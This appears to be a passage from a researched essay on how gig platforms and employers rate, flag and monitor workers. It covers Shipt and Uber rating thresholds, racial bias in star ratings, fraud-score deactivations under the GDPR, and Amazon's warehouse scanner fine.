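Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, explains its rating system in *Shopper Stats*, updated in August 2026. Customers give their shopper one to five stars, and the average of the last 50 ratings influences which orders Shipt offers the shopper. Shipt labels an average of 4.90 or more excellent, 4.80 to 4.89 good, 4.70 to 4.79 fair, and anything lower "at risk". It may email an at-risk shopper an optional refresher course. If the average keeps falling, the shopper risks deactivation, which closes their account and ends their work on the platform.

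Once a shopper has 50 ratings, Shipt ignores the lowest one. If the average then covers the other 49, a few angry customers have this effect on a shopper who gets five stars from everyone else:

| One-star ratings among the last 50 | Average | Shipt's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | Excellent |
| 2 | 4.92 | Excellent |
| 3 | 4.84 | Good |
| 4 | 4.76 | Fair |
| 5 | 4.67 | At risk |

A shopper who pleased 45 customers out of 50 could therefore be close to losing the work. She also can't make up for a bad rating by doing an outstanding job, because replacing an old five-star rating with a new one doesn't raise her average. She has to wait until the bad rating drops out of the last 50. If ratings usually averaged three stars, a delighted customer could offset an angry one.

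Pay can fall long before the average reaches 4.70. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), Shipt's algorithm offered the best-paying orders to the highest-rated shoppers. In September 2023 Elizabeth S., a shopper in Michigan, received two four-star ratings. Her offers slowed, and she made less than $150 on a Sunday instead of her usual $200. If her other 48 ratings were all five stars, her average was still at least 4.96. Shipt rejected her appeal against one of the ratings. Isabel H. in Houston got a one-star rating because the shop was out of many items on the customer's list, and she needed two weeks to recover.

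One slow Sunday could have been chance, since demand varies. But the report also cites investigations by the Los Angeles Times and ABC News, which found that as few as two low ratings cost shoppers at Instacart, a rival company, hundreds of dollars. In May 2022, Instacart relaxed its rules to give priority to anyone rated at least 4.7, while shoppers with lower ratings saw orders a few minutes later.

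Human Rights Watch interviewed 95 American gig workers between 2021 and 2023 and surveyed 127 in Texas. It found many of them through workers' organisations, online notices and other workers, so it probably heard from more people with grievances than a random sample would include. It says the survey results do not generalise to other workers, and it could not verify the earnings people reported. The interviews are good evidence of how a low rating can cut someone's income, but not of how often this happens.

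Other platforms tolerate lower ratings. DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained* gives a minimum average of 4.2 over the last 100 ratings, which a food courier could meet with 20 one-star ratings if the other 80 were five stars. But customer ratings also count towards a combined score that sorts couriers into Silver, Gold and Platinum. DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* explains that Platinum couriers get priority on all offers and can expect the shortest waits on average, so even a courier in no danger of deactivation has a reason to worry about a four-star rating.

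### Rating inflation

Ratings are so high partly because customers don't want to harm the workers they rate (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022, *Reputation inflation*). If three stars could lead to a driver getting less work, a considerate passenger gives four or five for an ordinary ride. This raises the average and makes four stars look bad, so considerate passengers start giving five.

*Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, examined an online marketplace where scores had risen sharply. Some of the rise came from greater satisfaction, but at least 35–45% came from customers applying lower standards. The marketplace also introduced a new feedback system. Customers were candid while their answers were private, but scores began to inflate once the feedback became public. Goodhart's law usually describes people gaming their own scores,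 but here customers made the scores less reliable by inflating them on the workers' behalf.

Some customers don't understand what star ratings mean in practice. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a Lyft driver in California who posted an explanation of the rating scale in his car. Next to four stars he wrote, "This driver sucks, fire him slowly". A passenger who thinks four stars means a good ride can unintentionally reduce a driver's income.

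### Racial bias on a home-services platform

When most workers have nearly perfect average ratings, slight differences in customers' generosity can decide who earns more. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles measured one such difference in a 2025 Nature study. They analysed 100,759 completed jobs and 69,971 customer ratings from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. Franklin writes in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that the researchers kept the platform's name confidential.

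White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. White workers got top marks 86.9% of the time and non-white workers 83.4%, according to the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, where two of the researchers work. At those rates, a non-white worker would average fewer than two more ratings below five stars than a white worker over 50 ratings. Yet the researchers estimated that non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

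Such a small gap in stars could have this effect because the platform used a worker's average rating to set his share of the revenue from later jobs. Franklin explains that a tenth of a star or less could move someone into a lower pay bracket. To use invented figures, suppose a platform pays $60 of each $100 job to workers with ratings above a cutoff and $45 to those below it. If 65 of every 100 white workers and 35 of every 100 non-white workers are above the cutoff, white workers make $54.75 per job on average and non-white workers make $50.25, or about 92 cents on the dollar, even though the two groups' average ratings may be only a few hundredths of a star apart.

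The platform then replaced the stars with thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. The racial gap in ratings disappeared, with white workers getting a thumbs up 95.9% of the time and non-white workers 95.4%. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* reports that the income gap also disappeared for new workers. Established workers may have taken longer to benefit because their averages still included old star ratings.

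Something else could have changed on the platform at the same time, so the researchers also ran online experiments, whose plans they registered in advance. Participants rated identical work by white or non-white workers on one of the two scales. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the team's summary, reports that participants with what psychologists call modern racist beliefs, a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality, were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. These beliefs had less effect on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In another version, the researchers kept the stars but told participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Participants with stronger racist beliefs then rated non-white workers more favourably than similar participants who had not received this instruction.

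### Why a coarser scale left less room for bias

The researchers think that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings made customers focus on whether the worker had done a good job. A customer with a slight prejudice can give four stars instead of five and still feel that he has praised the worker, but with thumbs he can only lower the rating by calling good work bad.

Suppose customers privately mark each job out of 100, and give five stars for a mark above 80 or, on a platform that uses thumbs, a thumbs up for a mark above 40. A prejudiced customer takes three points off a non-white worker's mark. This lowers the rating of jobs that deserved 81, 82 or 83 under stars, and of jobs that deserved 41, 42 or 43 under thumbs. If ten jobs in every hundred fall in the first range and one falls in the second, a customer who is just as prejudiced lowers nine-tenths fewer ratings after a switch from stars to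 thumbs. The switch would help less on a platform where many jobs fall just above the thumbs-up cutoff.

An appeals process could hardly have solved this problem, because no worker could prove that a particular four-star rating was unfair. The bias became visible only when researchers compared tens of thousands of ratings. Shipt discards ratings below five stars from customers who consistently rate shoppers poorly, but that would not catch a customer who rates non-white shoppers slightly lower than others.

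### What thumbs leave out

When customers can only give a thumbs up or thumbs down, a complaint about a late arrival looks the same as one about a flooded kitchen. It also takes many ratings to tell good workers from mediocre ones. If one worker displeases 4% of customers and another 8%, they can expect two and four thumbs down, respectively, in 50 jobs. But the worse worker will get two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time by luck alone.

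The researchers reply that little real detail was lost, since about 85% of customers already gave five stars. That is a fair point about the five-star ratings, but the other 15% of customers could still use their ratings to distinguish a small complaint from a serious one. The researchers have a better answer for jobs that need more detail, which is to ask several specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker arrived on time.

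Nobody yet knows how widely the result applies. The study covered one platform and only male workers, and its researchers have called for replication. Ravanera says in *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* that the change may also help with bias based on gender, age or disability, but that this needs further research. The home-services platform tied pay directly to workers' average rating, so the same change might do less for earnings where pay depends less on ratings.

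Ratings can also reduce discrimination. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) studied a platform where minority drivers with five or fewer reviews earned 11.6% less than similar majority drivers. The gap was 3.3% among experienced drivers. Customers behaved as if they expected a new minority driver to deserve about 3.06 stars, but these drivers averaged 4.92 over their first two rides. They worked harder than other newcomers and offered bigger discounts until their reviews corrected the prejudice. The gap may also have narrowed partly because low earners quit before they became experienced.

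In the paper's simulations, a more informative rating system reduced discrimination against new drivers by about a fifth. These drivers faced prejudice before anyone had ridden with them, and honest reviews were the remedy. The case for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which carry less information, comes from a home-services platform where prejudice affected the ratings themselves. A platform would need to find out which problem it has before changing its rating scale.

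### Blame for circumstances

Unprejudiced customers can still blame a worker for something outside the worker's control. In July 2024 the Bangladeshi government shut down the internet during protests, and Meem Jahan, a student who designs websites for clients abroad, lost five of those clients. The two who stayed had seen the news on the BBC. *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (Hasan and Hasan, 2026) reports her story and 148 other incidents, collected from interviews with 30 freelancers.

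Most of the power cuts and lost connections did no lasting damage. In 17 of the 21 incidents that led to lasting penalties, the penalties came from clients who took the freelancer's silence as a sign of unreliability and left, cancelled or gave a bad rating. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining people's conduct by their character while overlooking their situation. In an ordinary team, a colleague could correct the mistake the next day, but a freelance platform stores it as part of the worker's reputation and shows it to future clients without the explanation.

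The freelancers came from personal networks and Facebook groups, and the interviewers did not ask specifically how outages affected ratings, so the proportions are only a rough guide. It is still easy to see how outages could hurt ratings, because Fiverr, one of the platforms involved, measures how often freelancers send a first reply within 24 hours, and they can't reply without electricity.

Some platforms now try to account for circumstances outside a worker's control. DoorDash removes ratings below five stars when they result from problems such as a long wait at the restaurant, extreme weather or a system-wide outage. It is also testing a separate "quality rate". After checking a customer's report, it deducts 1% for a missing or damaged item and 3% for a wrong or undelivered order. Workers can dispute a verified record of what went wrong more easily than a star rating, but the platform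 has to be able to determine the cause.

### Better driving in Chicago

The best evidence that ratings improve conduct comes from Uber. *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (Savchuk, 2025) describes a study by the economists Susan Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo and Bharat Chandar of about 6.9 million rides near downtown Chicago in early 2017. They used data from drivers' phones to measure speed, braking and phone use, instead of relying on passengers' opinions. Passengers gave higher ratings to smoother and safer trips. The drivers Uber removed for low ratings had driven measurably worse than average.

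Uber drivers who were warned about low ratings used their phones less, sped less and took more efficient routes. They were still driving better after Uber told them that they were no longer at risk. Passengers continued to rate them, though, so this does not show how they would drive without ratings. Warned drivers have also usually just had a run of low ratings, and some might have improved without the warning.

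A randomised experiment avoided that problem. The economists gave some drivers a detailed dashboard of their behaviour on individual trips. These drivers improved more than a control group, and the worst tenth improved most. The published paper, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, reports that UberX drivers behaved much like the licensed taxi drivers who took bookings through Uber. The taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes, while the UberX drivers did better on speeding and sudden braking.

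Ratings work less well for things that passengers cannot judge. A stranger to the city may give five stars to a friendly driver who overcharged her by taking a longer route. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, compared drivers' routes with the best available ones. Taxi drivers took detours of about 7% on airport routes, and longer ones with passengers from out of town. Uber drivers had ratings to protect, but they too were more likely to take detours on airport trips when high demand had pushed up fares.

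### Friendliness and abuse

Instacart's *Shopping with quality* tells shoppers to be "authentic and genuine in all dealings" and, a few lines later, says that good produce leads to five-star ratings. Rewarding shoppers with ratings makes their friendliness weaker evidence of kindness, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model of rewarded good deeds, though a customer who only wants pleasant service loses nothing.

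Pressure to be pleasant does workers more harm when customers behave badly. *Beyond Riding* (2025) describes how strict rating thresholds push drivers to stay friendly and respectful however passengers behave. The Strategic Organizing Center (2023), a coalition of labour unions, surveyed more than 900 American drivers and reported a fear that cancelling a ride with a violent passenger would lead to a bad review and then deactivation. A driver with this fear may risk physical harm to protect a rating. UBC's *Delay and deflect*, a summary of research on women gig workers, also reports that drivers avoided confronting customers who made them uncomfortable because platforms give priority to workers with higher ratings.

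Other evidence suggests that many women confront harassers anyway. In *Women Ridesharing Drivers' Responses to Sexual Violence on the Job*, 32 drivers described 69 cases of sexual violence, and confrontation was the most common response. The samples are small and the studies cover different behaviour. A driver might ignore a crude remark to protect her rating but shout at a man who grabs her. Confrontation often failed. In the 47 incidents that Crowley (2025) examined, the passengers most often continued the abuse.

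Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) describes similar safety problems outside the United States. It introduces a report on workers' experiences in nine countries, including India, Kenya and Mexico. Agnes Mwongera, a driver in Nairobi, said that a passenger assaulted her and that her company never responded when she reported it. Ratings may have played no part in her case, but it suggests that drivers can have trouble getting a response even to a serious complaint, while a passenger can lower a driver's average with one tap. Like the American interviews, these are examples and don't show how common such treatment is.

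### The platforms' replies

Human Rights Watch wrote to seven of the companies before publishing its American report, and five did not reply to the final letters. Lyft replied that app-based work gives millions of people flexibility that ordinary jobs do not. That is true for many workers but does not answer the complaint about ratings. Amazon said that a human is always involved when it ends a delivery driver's work. No company supplied the data on pay and ratings that Human Rights Watch had requested. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *HRW report finds exploitative working conditions for gig workers* records that Uber did not respond to the 2026 report either.

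Human Rights Watch wants the United States to ban systems that allocate work by rating. A ban would protect a shopper like Elizabeth S. from losing orders over two four-star ratings, but it could also weaken a driver's incentive to put the phone away. Drivers improved when the Chicago dashboards gave them better information about their driving, which suggests a less drastic option. A platform could give workers similar feedback in private and save penalties for serious problems it has verified, such as dangerous driving or undelivered orders.

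## Fraud scores and automatic dismissal of ride-hailing drivers

A ride-hailing platform has good reason to remove a driver who cheats passengers, but only if the driver really cheated. Uber and its rival Ola used software to look for signs of fraud, and drivers sued them over it. In three rulings on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had closed three drivers' accounts without meaningful human involvement. The court also ordered both companies to explain much more about their automated decisions.

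### Accusations from software

Uber's software checked drivers' records against dozens of rules. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes one pattern the software looked for, repeated cancellations within a short time. Uber treated this as possible "cancellation fraud", though a driver with engine trouble might leave the same record. Four drivers who had lost their accounts sued. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber told each of them the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

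Ola gave drivers a "fraud probability score". Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement from the group that backed all three cases, explains that Ola used these scores and drivers' earnings profiles in automated decisions about rides and fares. A driver with a bad score could therefore lose income without being told that Ola suspected fraud.

An open accusation can harm a driver beyond one app. The appeal court noted that the accusation might affect a driver's taxi licence, and Uber had warned in an email that it might also tell the police.

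### Why a flag is weak evidence of guilt

Suppose that 1% of a platform's 10,000 drivers cheat, and that its software catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the honest drivers. It flags 90 of the 100 cheats and 198 of the 9,900 honest drivers. Only 90 of the 288 flagged drivers, or 31%, are guilty. Yet the software has classified 9,792 of the 10,000 drivers correctly, so the company could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy.

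The 198 honest drivers are false positives, meaning innocent people flagged as guilty. They outnumber the cheats because the base rate, the share of drivers who cheat, is so low. The same software gives very different results at other base rates:

| Share of drivers who cheat | Guilty drivers flagged | Innocent drivers flagged | Share of flagged drivers who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
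| 0.5% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 2% | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |

If a share *p* of drivers cheat, the share of flagged drivers who are guilty is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

The share of flagged drivers who are guilty passes one half when *p*, the share of all drivers who cheat, is about 2.2%. A successful crackdown therefore makes later accusations less reliable. If cheating falls from 5% to 1% and the software stays the same, the share of flagged drivers who are guilty falls from 70% to 31%.

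Repeated checks add false positives. If the platform runs the software every month and its errors are independent, more than a fifth of honest drivers will get at least one flag within a year. In practice, the software would probably flag the same honest drivers repeatedly, such as those with unreliable cars. Fewer honest drivers would then come under suspicion, but those who did would find it harder to clear themselves.

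These figures are invented, and the real error rates could be higher or lower. The law firm Ropes & Gray mentions reports that the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, had seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers complained of false fraud accusations. But guilty drivers can complain too, and the union's count does not include drivers who never came forward. The Amsterdam rulings don't establish the error rates either, because they concerned data protection and not whether the drivers had cheated.

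### The right to an explanation

The drivers relied on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see their data and get meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

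According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, one group of drivers asked under these articles how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings. The summary also records that the Ola drivers asked about their fraud scores, their earnings profiles and how the company allocated rides.

Both companies replied that an explanation would expose trade secrets. Uber added that people could use the information to get around its fraud checks, which is a reasonable worry, as the Kenyan phone experiment showed. Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their approximate weights, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The court did not ask for the code. It thought that partial disclosure would protect the companies' secrets well enough,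 so a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate.

This seems a fair compromise. A driver who learns that Uber objected to six cancellations on one evening can use a garage bill to show that the car had broken down. The same information gives little help to an organised fraudster, who could have guessed that cancellations count.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on secrecy again in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit checks. It held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person assessed can see. The company can no longer decide this itself, but the person must still wait for the regulator or court to act.

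The Hague District Court had already ruled against a government fraud system, SyRI, in 2020. SyRI linked official data to find people whom the Dutch state might investigate for welfare fraud. Biber recounts that the court found a violation of the right to private life because the legislation gave too little information about how the system worked. The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22.

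### The reviewers in Kraków

Uber denied that its software had dismissed anyone. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, the company said that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and closed a driver's account only if two employees agreed. The district court accepted this in 2021 as meaningful human intervention.

According to WageIndicator, the appeal court had no examples or figures of cases in which Uber's review team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on the conversation. Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had, and three of the four drivers had no chance to respond. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

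Biber writes that the court also considered the team's location in Kraków, Poland. This is the weakest of the court's reasons, since a reviewer in Kraków can phone a driver in London, and the fact that nobody phoned matters much more than where the team was.

The remaining driver lost his case because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The interview is good evidence that a person was involved, but it does not prove that the interviewer was willing to change the decision. The ruling also leaves a gap in the law, because the court read Article 15 as requiring an explanation only for fully automated decisions. A company that adds a genuine human review may therefore owe the driver less of an explanation than one that doesn't. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not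 fully automated. That approach makes more sense, because a driver who wants to dispute a fraud flag needs to know what caused it, even if a person agreed with it.

### SCHUFA and borrowed judgements

A similar gap appears when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, rates how likely people are to pay their debts, and banks use its scores to decide on loans. In 2018 a person with a negative score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and the agency described only the basics, citing commercial secrecy. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might never get an answer, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

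In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score itself counts as an automated decision when another party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had argued that in such cases a bank merely applies a credit agency's score.

The SCHUFA ruling could help a driver whose human reviewer relies heavily on a fraud score, because a court could treat the score as the real decision and apply Article 22 of the GDPR to it. But the court would have to extend the ruling's reasoning, since SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, while Uber used its own software and reviewers.

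### Penalties and later cases

ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* reports that after the drivers won in April 2023, Uber sent them more information about the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decision. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber owed two drivers €584,000, or 146 days of penalties at €4,000 a day. The judge refused to cap the amount and suggested that Uber might be withholding information deliberately. ADCU is the union on the winning side, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by an EU agency, gives the same figures. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court accepted Uber's explanation to another driver.

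A separate complaint by 171 French drivers led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber had suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case, and its announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

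Uber disputes much of this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that Uber said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that a computer never made a permanent deactivation decision. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, and even a brief suspension can cost a driver the week's rent. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* stated in October 2026 that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and that there was no final ruling yet.

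Drivers are now trying to apply Article 22 to decisions much smaller than dismissal. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports a claim on behalf of drivers in seven European countries over automated pay and ride allocation. The appeal court gave them some encouragement in 2023, when it found that Uber's pricing affected drivers considerably because it applied to every ride. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the claim, puts the average loss at £5,337 a year for the two-thirds of British drivers in its data who earned less. The claimants commissioned this preliminary estimate, and the data came from drivers' own access requests, so those drivers may not be typical.

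### New rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with dismissal more directly than the GDPR. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. These rights also cover decisions that software supports but does not make, which closes the gap that Metikoš criticised. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there has been little time to see how platforms respond. James Farrar, the ADCU's general secretary, predicted in 2023 that it would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it, and Uber's conduct after the April ruling gives some support to his warning.

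The directive also requires countries to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform controls the work. This matters for deactivation because employees are usually protected against unfair dismissal. A lower Dutch court found that Uber drivers were employees, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to give all of them that status in January 2026, according to Eurofound (2026).

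Drivers in Britain, who brought most of the Amsterdam cases, fall outside the directive, as do drivers in Nairobi or Delhi. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, scheduled negotiations for June 2026 on a treaty covering platform work worldwide. JURIST's *Rights group urges binding gig worker protections in ILO platform labor treaty*, written before the talks, cites a World Bank estimate that up to 435 million people earn money through such platforms. The treaty would bind only the countries that ratify it, so even strong terms would not by themselves protect drivers elsewhere.

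### What makes human review real

European guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. That is a sensible minimum, but a reviewer can have both and still approve whatever the software recommends. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated systems and so overlook contrary evidence or not look for any.

In the earlier example, 198 of the 288 flagged drivers were innocent. If a reviewer approves 95% of flags without really checking them, about 188 innocent drivers are dismissed, and 31% of the dismissed drivers are guilty, the same share as among those flagged. A better reviewer might confirm 90% of the guilty and clear 90% of the innocent, which would dismiss 81 guilty drivers and about 20 innocent ones. If two such reviewers had to agree and their mistakes were independent, the platform would dismiss 73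 guilty drivers and two innocent ones, while 27 of the 100 cheats would keep driving.

Uber's rule that two employees must agree could be a strong safeguard, but only if they don't make the same mistakes. Two people who read the same record of cancellations will probably both miss that engine trouble caused them. The driver knows about it, so a conversation before dismissal is more useful than having a third employee review the same record. The driver needs to know the specific accusation beforehand to use that conversation well.

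Platforms should also publish how often reviewers overrule the software. At a base rate of 1%, a low figure would be a bad sign, though not proof of rubber-stamping, since nearly all the flags might be correct. A more direct test would be to give reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged cases and hide the flags from half the reviewers. If those who can see the flags find far more fraud in the same files, they are probably deferring to the software.

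## Electronic monitoring of employees

Electronic monitoring is the automatic recording of employees' activity by software, cameras or sensors. Uber's fraud checks were one form, and similar systems monitor warehouse staff, waiters and office workers. Monitoring can reduce a specific offence, such as stealing from the till, if the software can detect it and employees expect a penalty. It has less effect on unrecorded conduct, and in some experiments people behaved worse when they knew they were being monitored.

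*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports that worldwide demand for monitoring software more than doubled in April 2020, when offices were closed. It describes a marketing company in Florida whose software takes a screenshot of each employee's desktop every ten minutes and records how long the employee spends on each activity. The company uses these records to judge productivity and identify rule-breakers. Fortune (2023), citing the New York Times, reports that eight of ten major private employers in the United States track productivity, and that employees with poor figures can miss out on a bonus or promotion.

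In *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2021) cite estimates that misconduct costs American firms as much as $600 billion a year, and point out that employers know less about what off-site workers are doing. The total is a rough guess because nobody can count thefts that go unnoticed.

### Scanners in Amazon's French warehouses

Workers in Amazon's large French warehouses carry a scanner, which they use when they shelve an item, take it down or pack it. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), an announcement by the French data protection authority, explains that Amazon used the scans to calculate figures for each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity. Three of the indicators led to a legal dispute:

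| Indicator | What triggered it |
|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | Scanning an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one |
| "Idle time" | A scanner inactive for ten minutes or more |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | A scanner inactive for between one and ten minutes |

The first indicator counted very fast scanning as an error, on the theory that people who rush make more mistakes. Supervisors used the live figures to decide who needed coaching and who should move to another task. They also used the records to assess employees every week, plan training and form teams.

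Amazon kept all of this data for 31 days. A worker who scanned an item every ten seconds for seven hours would produce 2,520 scans a day, or about 55,000 over 22 shifts, which is more than a foreman could have recorded by hand.

Scanner inactivity is used as a proxy for worker inactivity. Someone whose scanner was inactive for 12 minutes might have been chatting, but might also have been clearing up a broken bottle or showing a new colleague where to find something. The scanner records the gap but not the reason for it, and CNIL objected that employees could have to justify every interruption. None of the three indicators measures character, but a supervisor who looks through a month of gaps could easily decide that someone is lazy.

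### The fine and the appeal

CNIL investigated after press reports, and employees also complained to it. On 27 December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, the subsidiary that runs the warehouses, €32 million. CNIL accepted that the company needed scanners to manage its orders, but found the three indicators too intrusive and a month too long to store the data. It said supervisors could manage with live data and weekly totals. In setting the amount, CNIL considered the continuous pressure on several thousand workers and the competitive advantage Amazon gained from it. The fine also covered lesser breaches, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly and letting several people share one account for viewing security footage.

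Amazon appealed, and Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* quotes the company calling CNIL's conclusions "factually incorrect". On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of court rulings, reports that the court found the indicators lawful because they went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy, health or safety. But the court agreed with CNIL that Amazon should not have kept them all for 31 days, because the GDPR requires a company to limit personal data to what it needs for its purpose, and Amazon had not shown why it needed every indicator for that long.

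PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons. The 1.25-second rule applied to only one of the four main warehouse tasks, and Amazon used it to find misplaced items, not to set the pace of work. The idle-time indicator ignored short pauses and did not govern workers' legally required breaks.

CNIL wrote that the third indicator recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes, while the court said it covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. A five-minute visit to the toilet in the middle of a shift would count under CNIL's description but not under the court's. Their disagreement about privacy may therefore have been partly about what Amazon was recording.

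The ruling lets a supervisor notice a problem the same day but makes it harder to compile a long record of a worker's pauses. This is a reasonable compromise, though it could hurt a worker disputing an appraisal. If only a weekly total survives, she cannot show that all her idle time came on the afternoon when the conveyor broke down. Amazon could solve this by letting workers enter a reason for a pause and keeping the reason with the total. The court had to decide only whether the indicators were lawful, so the case does not settle whether they made anyone work more carefully.

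### Theft in restaurants

The best evidence that monitoring reduces dishonesty comes from *Cleaning House*, by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee. The study examined 392 restaurants in 39 American states before and after they adopted software that searches sales records for signs of theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not have it yet. Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud* reports that theft fell by 22% and that revenue rose by an average of $2,982 a week per restaurant, or about 7%.

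The drop in theft can explain only a small part of the extra revenue. If $2,982 is 7% of revenue, an average restaurant took in about $42,600 a week. Security Magazine (2014) cites analysts who put employee theft at 1% of restaurant revenue, which would be about $426 a week. A 22% reduction in theft would save about $94 a week, or roughly 3% of the extra revenue.

The rest presumably came from staff selling more. A waiter who can no longer pocket cash may try harder to earn tips by offering another round of drinks. Pierce and his co-authors found that most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour rather than from dishonest staff leaving. This counts against the idea that some employees are simply thieves and the only remedy is to find and dismiss them.

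Some caution is still warranted about a revenue gain thirty times the likely savings from theft. If managers introduced the software along with other changes, such as new menus or closer supervision, the comparison would also include the effects of those changes. The 22% figure covers only theft that the software could detect, so a waiter who switched to giving friends free drinks without ringing them up would appear to have stopped stealing.

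Pierce argues that this kind of monitoring is less intrusive than cameras. He has a point, since a restaurant has to record its sales anyway and the software looks only for specific kinds of fraud. By contrast, the screenshots in Florida can capture an employee's message to their doctor as well as their online shopping.

### False pledges at a call centre

A field experiment by Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor, published in 2002, tested how employees behave when monitoring appears to weaken. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* explains that it involved 768 employees of an American telemarketing company, who asked for charitable donations by phone. They earned more when more people agreed to give, so they had a reason to invent pledges. The company discouraged this by calling back some of the supposed donors.

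In the experiment, the company varied the number of detected false pledges it reported back to the callers. Some callers cheated more when getting caught seemed less likely, as economists would predict of a "rational cheater" who weighs the gain against the risk. But a substantial share did not respond to the change. Callers who thought the employer treated them well were less likely to take advantage, which Rebitzer attributes to a feeling of reciprocity.

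Monitoring had therefore been restraining some callers, while others needed less of it or none. An average for the whole workforce would hide this difference, just as the average correlation in the 1920s honesty tests could hide children who were honest everywhere. However, the researchers did not assign fair treatment at random, and callers who were already conscientious may have got on better with their managers.

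The pay scheme had also created much of the temptation. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a later experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers and 6,500 calls. Workers were more productive when their pay depended on their performance relative to colleagues than under a fixed wage, but they also cheated and sabotaged colleagues considerably more. A company with a cheating problem should probably review what it rewards before buying monitoring software.

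### Cheating under surveillance

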